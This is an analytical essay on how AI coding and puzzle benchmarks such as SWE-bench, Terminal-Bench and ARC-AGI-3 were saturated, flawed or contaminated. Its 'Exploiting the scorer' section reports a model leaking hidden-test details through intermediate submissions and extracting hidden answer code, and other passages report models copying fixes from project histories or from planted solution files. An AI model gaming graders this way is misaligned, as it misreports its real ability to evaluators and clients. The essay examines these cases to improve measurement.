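SWE-bench has no human baseline, so there is no obvious score at which to call it solved. OpenAI expects a typical engineer to solve less than 100% of the tasks. If the threshold is 80%, AI systems reached it within 18 months of the release of SWE-bench Verified, or within 28 months of the release of the original. But most of the tasks are small. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an engineer who could work out the fix would need under 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45.

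### Why OpenAI withdrew its support

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them.

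In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One hidden test imports a function named get_annotation, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working solution with any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

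The 59.4% isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be

100 − 16.4 = 83.6%.

The best score at the time, 80.9%, was less than three points below that. Extrapolating the earlier trend towards 100% would have meant predicting that models would solve some impossible tasks. The slowdown mostly reflected faults in the test rather than a limit of the models.

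Digital Applied (2026) reported higher scores in June, between 80% and 95% for the leading dozen models, all from the models' own developers. Scores near the top of that range require passing many of the problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. Some may only be difficult, and a model can guess a missing detail, but it can also remember the answer. In one problem that GPT-5.2 solved, the tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model noted in its reasoning that the parameter had probably been added in a later version of the software.

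OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 varied its prompts to draw out memorized details. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including its line numbers, when given little more than the task's identifier.

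This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. Jimenez and colleagues compared problems from before and after 2023 and found that most of the early models did about equally well on both, so exposure to a project's code had not obviously helped them. OpenAI's evidence is more worrying because later models remembered the fixes themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

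### SWE-bench Pro and its private code

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, released it on 19 September 2025 with 1,865 harder problems from 41 repositories. The average fix changes 107 lines in four files. They split the problems into three sets:

- The public set has 731 problems. Its projects use licences that discourage companies from including the code in commercial training data.
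- The commercial set has 276 problems from code that Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, bought from start-ups. The code is private, but Scale AI publishes the scores.
- The held-out set has 858 problems that resemble the public ones. Scale AI keeps it private to check later whether developers have fitted their models to the public set.

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise is real but exaggerated, because the test conditions changed. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per problem. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under those limits, but Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists it at 42.7% with 250 turns and no cost limit. The best early score without the cost limit was about 44%, already more than half of the later 80.3%.

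Claude Fable 5 achieved the 80.3% on its developer's own harness, according to Wombatech, a site that relays benchmark results. On Scale AI's standard harness, the highest public score in autumn 2026 was 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Morph, a vendor that tracks the leaderboards, notes that several of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, have no entry there, so 61.5% probably understates what models could do on that harness. The two scores can't be compared directly because they come from different harnesses.

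The scores on private code are a better check on whether models had learned more than the public answers.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% |

Every model scored lower on the private code than on the public code. Opus 4.5 lost about half its score, while Opus 4.6 lost less than a tenth. The models could have memorised public answers, or the private code could be harder, and the table doesn't distinguish between these causes. Some of the comparisons may also mix scores from tests with different limits. Wombatech's list compares Sonnet 4's 9.1% on the private code with the 42.7% it scored on the public code with 250 turns, but its public score under the tighter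 limits was 17.6%.

The best private score nevertheless rose from 17.8% to 51.5% in about a year, proportionally as much as the best public score on Scale AI's harness. Looser limits may explain part of both increases. But memorised fixes can't explain much of the improvement on code that outsiders had never seen, so most of that improvement was probably real.

In July 2026 OpenAI also audited Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code examined the problems and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the public problems were broken and retracted its recommendation. It found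 less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

Some of these faults can raise scores. For 9.4% of the set, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. If the other faulty problems, 24.7% of the set, blocked every correct solution, a model could score at most about 75% with correct solutions, which is below the reported 80.3%. Either many of those problems were harder than they should have been but still solvable, or some solutions passed for the wrong reasons.

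There is evidence for the second explanation, though not for that particular score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which can include the fix the agent is supposed to write. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) altered the official test environment to block such copying.

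### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of work at the command line, such as managing files, administering a system and processing data. As in OSWorld, the agent works in an isolated environment and a program checks the result.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 44.5% for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the benchmark's first version. By the summer of 2026 the benchmark was at version 2.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on it, according to Enterprise DNA. The difference between the two scores doesn't measure progress since release, because they come from different models and versions and the first is not a launch score.

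Revising a benchmark keeps it useful but complicates forecasts about it. If the makers replace the easiest tasks whenever scores get high, scores might never reach the threshold, even after systems have solved every task in the original release. A record of waiting times should therefore count each substantially new version as a separate case.

### Exploiting the scorer

An agent that can run commands can sometimes find out how its work will be graded. It may then be scored as successful without doing the task, for instance by copying a stored answer or tailoring its output to the hidden tests.

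In June, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness (METR, 2026). It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

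The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the testers discard the attempts that involved cheating. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon by the first figure and within it by the other two.

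Each of the three methods has a drawback. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures can understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. For forecasts about useful work, the standard method of counting cheating as failure is the safest, because an answer tailored to the test doesn't give a client the work they need.

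Agents don't always use the solutions they find, however. Engländer and colleagues placed a file with the complete solution in the working folder of each Terminal-Bench task. The three models they tested came across the file in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. The files raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 44.5% to 55.9%. The model used them in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. If stronger models also make more use of what they find, a leak that had little effect on a benchmark's scores at release could inflate them later.

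### Why developers train for these tasks

Fixing bugs is paid work, and model developers routinely quoted their SWE-bench Verified scores when they launched new models. They therefore had much stronger commercial and publicity reasons to improve at this kind of task than at NetHack.

The format also makes training easy. A developer can apply the method of Jimenez and colleagues to other repositories, have a model attempt the resulting tasks, and reward it whenever the tests pass. The reward comes after a short task instead of a game of tens of thousands of turns. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 similar problems for training, from 37 repositories that the benchmark didn't use. In May 2025 the SWE-bench team released SWE-smith, another source of training tasks. Engländer and colleagues got practice tasks resembling Terminal-Bench from an outside vendor.

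They also trained one copy of a model on practice tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores, and another on the Terminal-Bench-like tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with solutions available. The first copy succeeded on 44.2% of first attempts and the second on 34.5%. With ten attempts per task, the first solved 65.8% of tasks and the second 69.0%. Training on tasks close to the test raised the first-attempt score, the usual measure, by almost ten points, but the model seems to have learned a narrower range of approaches.

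When tasks are public, commercially valuable and easy to check, developers can train towards them, which probably shortens the time to solution. No study has isolated the effect of commercial value. SWE-bench tasks are also much shorter than a game of NetHack, a failed test run sets the agent back only a little, and developers had trained models on a great deal of code before training them on issues. The speed of progress on SWE-bench is therefore a good guide for other tests with all of these features, but a poor one for tests that have private tasks and measure skills nobody is paid to automate.

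## ARC-AGI-3, March to September 2026

Most of ARC-AGI-3's games are private, and no employer pays for skill at unfamiliar puzzles, so developers had less reason to train for it than for SWE-bench. The best official score still rose faster, from 0.5% when ARC Prize released the test on 25 March 2026 to 62.7% on 3 September. Researchers also ran the same models with different harnesses, which helps separate what a model can do from what the software around it adds.

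### How ARC Prize made the games

ARC Prize set up its own studio, which built all 135 games by hand. *ARC-AGI-3* lists the rules the designers followed. A game may assume only that the player knows some simple geometry and physics, such as gravity, and understands that objects hold together and can collide and that some things pursue goals. It may not contain letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

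The designers also had a practical test of novelty. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The designers also ran random play for up to a million steps to check that it would not win any level after the first.

The 110 private games have largely different mechanics from the 25 public ones. Lukas Donkers, one of the developers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AI laboratories could train their models on the private games if they leaked.

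### One public game, step by step

In the public game cd82, the player has a container of paint and has to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. Nobody explains this. A player might work it out as follows:

1. The player presses the key for ACTION3, and the container turns.
2. The player presses ACTION5, and paint colours one side of the picture.
3. After another turn and another press of ACTION5, the paint lands on a different side. The direction of the container must decide where the colour goes.
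4. The player notices the pattern in the corner and guesses that the aim is to reproduce it.
5. The player turns and pours until the two match. The next level appears, which confirms the guess.

Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all six levels, and two never got past the second. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the model had identified by its fourth action that ACTION3 turns the container and by its sixth that ACTION5 applies paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan for copying the pattern.

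### The human testers

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Each spent 90 minutes at a test centre, received $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each public game. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Testers finished 145 of 342 attempts across the 25 games, or 42%. So although people can collectively solve every game, a typical person who tries one will probably not finish it, and the private games are harder.

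### How the score works

For each level that a system completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

*ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level where the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100. The ratio is 0.1, and the level score is its square, 0.01, or 1%. This could not occur in an official test, because ARC Prize limits costs by stopping a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

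Each level is weighted by its number, so the second level counts twice as much as the first and the third counts three times as much. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions.

| Level | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2/15 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 6.25% | 4/15 | 1.7% |
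| 5 | Not finished | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

The system finishes four of the five levels but scores only 26.7%. The overall result is the average over all games.

On 14 April, three weeks after the release, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player. In at least one level, players had to make a choice without enough information, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky player had set a standard that others could not reach by skill alone. ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that excellent play on other levels can offset one slightly slow level. (The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems.

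### From 0.5% to 62.7%

These are the main official results on the 55 semi-private games, all with ARC Prize's standard harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 1 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
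| By 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March scores are about as close to first-contact scores as any in this field, because the semi-private games were new and secret. Laboratories did, however, know the format from the 2025 preview.

Because of the weights, early progress barely raises the score. In a six-level game, the first level counts for only 1/21 of the score. If all 55 games had six levels, a system that finished only the first level of each, at the human pace, would score 4.8%. Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% would correspond to finishing about six such levels. Finishing the first three levels of every game would give 29%, close to the score of Opus 5. The second and third levels would therefore add 24 points, compared with 4.8 for the first. Some of the suddenness of the rise in July comes from this scoring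 formula.

Neither of the new models scored in May beat the best result from March, so the May scores showed no sign of the later jump. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* puts Anthropic's Fable models at around 20%, which would make the rise from 7.8% to 30.2% less abrupt. But the article also calls 7.8% the previous record, so the 20% may not have been an official score.

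OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The size of the improvement depends on the harness. It would be 37 points with the standard harness, but only 0.1 points with OpenAI's own memory management, which GPT-6 Astra had already used to score 99.9%.

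### The Kaggle contest

ARC Prize also runs a contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, using the 55 games it guards most closely. The contest measures something different because entrants work under strict limits on computing power and must publish their solutions to win a prize. All three winners of the first milestone prize, which ran to the end of June, used small open-weight models that they could run themselves.

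The winning entry, from Tufa Labs, turned the game state into Python variables and had a model with 27 billion parameters write and run code to choose its actions. When the conversation grew too long, the program dropped the oldest messages. The team found that the model played worse with hand-built tools than when it improvised. The second and third entries gave pictures of the board to a slightly larger model and asked it for the next action.

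Tufa Labs had also won the 2025 contest on the preview games, with a much simpler method. A small network learned which actions would change the screen, and the program tried those actions until something worked. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, far above the leading language models' scores at the full release. The full release used different games and a different number of them, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that informed trial and error initially worked at least as well as the models' reasoning.

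The first eligible agent to score 100% wins the contest's $700,000 grand prize, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. Entries closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December.

### What the models got wrong, and what changed

In May, ARC Prize went through 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing the public games and found three common kinds of failure.

In the most frequent failure, as in cd82, a model saw what an action did but didn't work out the rule behind it. In another game, Opus 4.7 discovered how to rotate and place a shape, then pursued the wrong goal because it mistook a change in the top row for progress.

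Models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, then wasted actions on moves that would make sense only in those games. GPT-5.5 treated one game about combining keys as Breakout. Knowledge from training, which had helped language models so much in NetHack and Pokémon, hindered them here, as the designers had intended.

Finally, models won a level without learning how the game worked. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required the player to push shapes into place, and the model kept clicking on targets until the run ended.

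The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and kept to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but then went back to guessing what kind of game it was playing. ARC Prize used AI coding tools to search the recordings, then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize analyzed it using a separate test that prompted it to describe its thinking.

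AI systems had made some progress by June. ARC Prize noted, in posts copied in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (szatkus, 2026), that Opus 4.8 interpreted the environments as objects and systems, whereas its predecessor had interpreted them as pictures. Opus 4.8 succeeded on early levels but still committed to a wrong sub-goal.

In July, Opus 5 wrote the tasks out in algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. It finished five public games that no model had beaten, four of them at or above the human level. Nineteen of the 25 public games were still unbeaten by any model.

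GPT-6 Astra's notes in September were even more compact. In one game it numbered the coloured mechanisms and wrote plans such as "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2". It also recorded which point on the grid operated which control. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, then added rules for combat, a model of the guards' patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Astra was stating a rule, testing it and carrying it over to the next level, which is almost the opposite of the failures in May.

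### Changing the harness and keeping the model

OpenAI found another reason for the low scores in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8% on small puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and short notes about them, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

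OpenAI changed both settings: it retained the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level with the official harness. OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so it isn't clear which change mattered more.

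This casts some doubt on ARC Prize's diagnosis from May. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, but any model would do that if it had to reinterpret the game before every move. Part of the failure may therefore have come from the harness.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games, at each of the model's reasoning effort levels. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness uses the same two features.

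| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the amount of reasoning before each move made a difference of up to 45 points, but it hardly mattered when the model could keep its reasoning from move to move. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to reconstruct it before every move, and more effort makes the reconstruction better. That would also explain why no hidden reasoning beats a little at the top of the table. A model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward.

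The adapter was also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or $342 per game, against $26,098 for the best run with the standard harness. Both runs cost more per game than human players, whom ARC Prize paid about $13 for each game they attempted.

Still, the harness explains only part of the rise. Under the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder private ones. Astra scored more than 50 points higher in both comparisons, so changing the model had a larger effect than changing the harness.

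### Harnesses built for the test

The two settings in OpenAI's experiment contain no information about the games, but other harnesses do. ARC Prize bases its main argument for a neutral harness on an experiment with those other harnesses.

The ARC Prize Foundation worked with researchers at Duke University, who built a harness that lets a model run Python code to search its record of past actions. They developed it on three public games and had no access to the rest. The foundation then ran Opus 4.6 on the full public set. On a variant of the game tr87, the model scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

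*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the 97.1% result that the model could read the grid and use the controls, so problems with these did not explain its failure without the harness. It also concludes that a harness's success on games its builders know does not carry over to games they don't know. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper does not list tr87 among the three games the harness targeted, so it is unclear how familiar the builders were with its mechanics. The harness may also have failed on bp35 because that game is harder. It is one of the hardest public games for people, and two of 14 testers finished it, compared with six of 12 for tr87.

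There is better evidence that scores on the public games mean little by themselves. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human solutions. Its list of unverified results, copied in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, shows 95.3% for a harness that ARC Prize built with as much human knowledge as possible. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program with memory and a tool for running code, scored 5.2% on the same games in May. Almost all of the difference came from human knowledge of the games.

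Companies have an interest in publishing such results. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, advertises a score of 99.95% for its kit. The kit logs the history of the game, and the model retrieves what it needs from the log. This general technique may well have helped, but only a test on private games can show whether a harness works on games its builders haven't studied.

### The dispute over fair conditions

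ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure models that nobody has specially prepared for the test, just as its human testers had no preparation. Its paper distinguishes overfitting to particular public games from overfitting to this type of game in general, for example by training a system on thousands of imitations. Either would raise the score without making the system better at anything else. Using a single minimal harness removes one way to overfit and puts all companies under the same conditions.

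OpenAI objects that no harness is neutral. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, so it argues that a harness that discards that reasoning doesn't test them as people use them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize may also have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the gap between 7.8% and 30.2% in July overstated the difference between the two models. But OpenAI's 38.3% doesn't show that its model was ahead, because that score comes from the public games.

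François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the objection. Harnesses built for the benchmark remain off limits, but he considers general settings acceptable if they are available to every customer, weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, and are reported along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

This distinction seems right. Letting a system keep a record of its own reasoning is like letting a human tester remember the previous move, whereas giving it a list of hints about the games would be a trick. In the spring, the foundation had predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products, as they had done earlier with step-by-step reasoning. But its decision also means that "the official score" can now refer to more than one number.

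### How general the improvement is

Opus 5 and the models after it are post-release models, and Anthropic has not explained the jump from 1.5% to 30.2%. Games of this kind are well suited to reinforcement learning because they run fast and the program can detect exactly when a player has won. A laboratory could have built thousands of similar games and rewarded its model for exploring, finding rules and correcting mistakes. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this, intended or not, had already happened with the two earlier ARC tests. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI did this for ARC-AGI-3.

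Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, is an outside check on the ARC-AGI-3 results. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the genre.

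Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games but scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

Comparing the sizes of the two gains isn't fair. ARC-AGI-3's formula squares efficiency and gives little weight to early levels, so a moderate improvement in ability can multiply a low score many times over. A test with a different formula would show a smaller gain for the same improvement. The tie with Fable 5 is harder to explain by the scoring formula, because Opus 5 was clearly ahead of the Fable models on ARC-AGI-3, if The Decoder's figure of about 20% is right. The tie suggests that some of Opus 5's advantage was specific to ARC's kind of game.

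The main evidence on the other side is that the official scores come from semi-private games, which developers can't see, though there is a small risk of leaks. Memorised solutions therefore can't account for a score of 62.7%, let alone 99.9%. But keeping the games secret offers less protection against training on thousands of similar ones.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even once they could win. It now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. This efficiency rules out the blind searching that won the preview contest, but not practice on similar games, which would also make a player efficient.

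The improvement is probably partly general and partly specific to short puzzle games with fixed rules, but the published results don't show how much is each. The Witness comparison covers Opus 5, whose official score was less than half GPT-6 Astra's. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a step change but does not claim that it is a general intelligence. It notes that the ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and have a definite end, unlike most real-world tasks.

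### How long ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 lasted

The two earlier tests used static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize required a score of 85% to win the grand prize on both tests, so 85% is a convenient threshold for comparing all three tests.

| Test | Released | First known score above 85% | Time |
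|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | By 24 July 2026 | At most 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 25 March 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 25 March 2026 | Not by 3 September 2026 | More than 5 months |

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was also slow and then sudden. General-purpose models took four years to get from 0%, with GPT-3, to 5%, with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Programs written for the test did much better, scoring about 20% in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, then scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Only the higher score passes the threshold, and OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

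The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a score of 90.4% for Opus 5 in July 2026. That is similar to the best earlier results, so some system had probably passed 85% before then.

Each new ARC-AGI test was harder for people than the one before, but lasted less time before AI systems solved it. An average puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and five minutes in ARC-AGI-2, and a successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game takes about eight minutes. The lengths of time the three tests lasted are not independent, because the methods that solved the first test already existed when ARC Prize released the other two, and laboratories were improving them quickly. If ARC-AGI-3 had come out in 2019, the same models would presumably have solved it in 2026, after nearly seven years.

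## Games the agent had never met

The General Video Game AI competition tested AI systems on hidden games before ARC Prize did. Starting in 2014, it gave entrants a set of small arcade games for practice and then ran their programs on games they had never seen, so tuning a program to the practice games was of limited use.

The organisers wrote the games in the Video Game Description Language. A short text file defines a game's objects, what happens when two of them touch, and how the game ends. For example, a rule might make a key disappear when the player's character touches it. The levels are maps made of keyboard characters. New games are easy to write in this format, so the organisers could keep replacing games that entrants had already seen.

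### Planning and learning

The competition had a planning track and a learning track. In the planning track, a program could copy the current state of the game and simulate moves in the copy. Suppose a monster stands between the hero and a door. A planning program might proceed like this:

1. It copies the game.
2. It tries a sequence of moves in the copy, such as two steps to the right and an attack, and records whether the hero survives and scores.
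3. It tries other sequences until its thinking time runs out, mostly variations on those that went well.
4. It plays the first move of the best sequence in the real game and starts again.

The program needs no experience of the game, because the copy shows what every move does. But it can't try every sequence of moves. With five possible actions, there are nearly ten million (5^10) sequences of just ten moves. If the only reward comes after 30 moves, the program will almost never find it by simulation.

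In the learning track, a program could not simulate moves, so it had to play to find out which actions helped, as the deep Q-network (DQN) did on Atari games.

In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of program and several language models on six of the competition framework's games. These games are public, so the results show the difference between the methods but are not competition scores. The last column averages the six win rates.

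| Player | Method | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Realsokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | Planning | 100% | 56% | 68% | 0% | 24% | 76% | 54% |
| MCTS | Planning | 100% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 24% | 32% |
| RHEA | Planning | 100% | 4% | 24% | 0% | 24% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | Learning | 64% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| DQN | Learning | 56% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
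| o3-mini | Language model | 80% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 52% | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 16% | 0% | 36% | 4% | 28% | 8% | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Even the weakest planning program won about twice as often as the better learning program. The planning programs won every game of Aliens, a shooting game in which a few moves of lookahead are enough to dodge and aim. None of them won Realsokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, probably because its reward is too many moves away for them to find by looking ahead.

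The planning programs' advantage came mostly from having a perfect simulator, which they could use to check any rule, whereas the learning programs had to discover the rules by playing. A 54% win rate with a simulator is therefore weak evidence of how well a program would handle unknown rules without one. Few commercial games provide a simulator, so this kind of planning never became a general way to play new games.

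### Language models that know the rules

GVGAI-LLM gives a language model the rules in plain English. At every step, the model also receives the map, a key to the map's symbols, its character's position and the available actions, then chooses one action. It has no memory of earlier steps and can't run code or simulate moves. The test therefore measures whether a model can apply rules it has been told. This is easier than ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules.

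GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played all 118 games in the collection and failed on 477 of the 540 levels. Its win rate was 10.27%, and only about half of its actions had any useful effect. In some games it kept walking into a wall between it and a key, apparently aware of the goal but unable to find a way around. Another common mistake was to do nothing when the next step was obvious. Some models also behaved as if the character had vanished after it picked up a key, because the character's symbol on the map changes at that point.

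Li and colleagues conclude that language models can't plan a path the way a search program does, but their own results give less reason for pessimism. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, had a higher average than two of the three planning programs, even though it couldn't run simulations. Its 52% in Sokoban was the best result of any player. But with about 25 games per result, that is only about three more wins than the best planning program, and people have written a great deal about Sokoban, which may have helped the model. The low scores came from particular models, all now well over a year old.

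In GVGAI-LLM, adding a history of up to 20,000 tokens to the prompt did not raise win rates in most games, whereas keeping the model's earlier reasoning made a large difference in ARC-AGI-3. These results are compatible because an ARC-AGI-3 player has to learn the rules from what happened earlier, while a GVGAI-LLM player can read them at every step.

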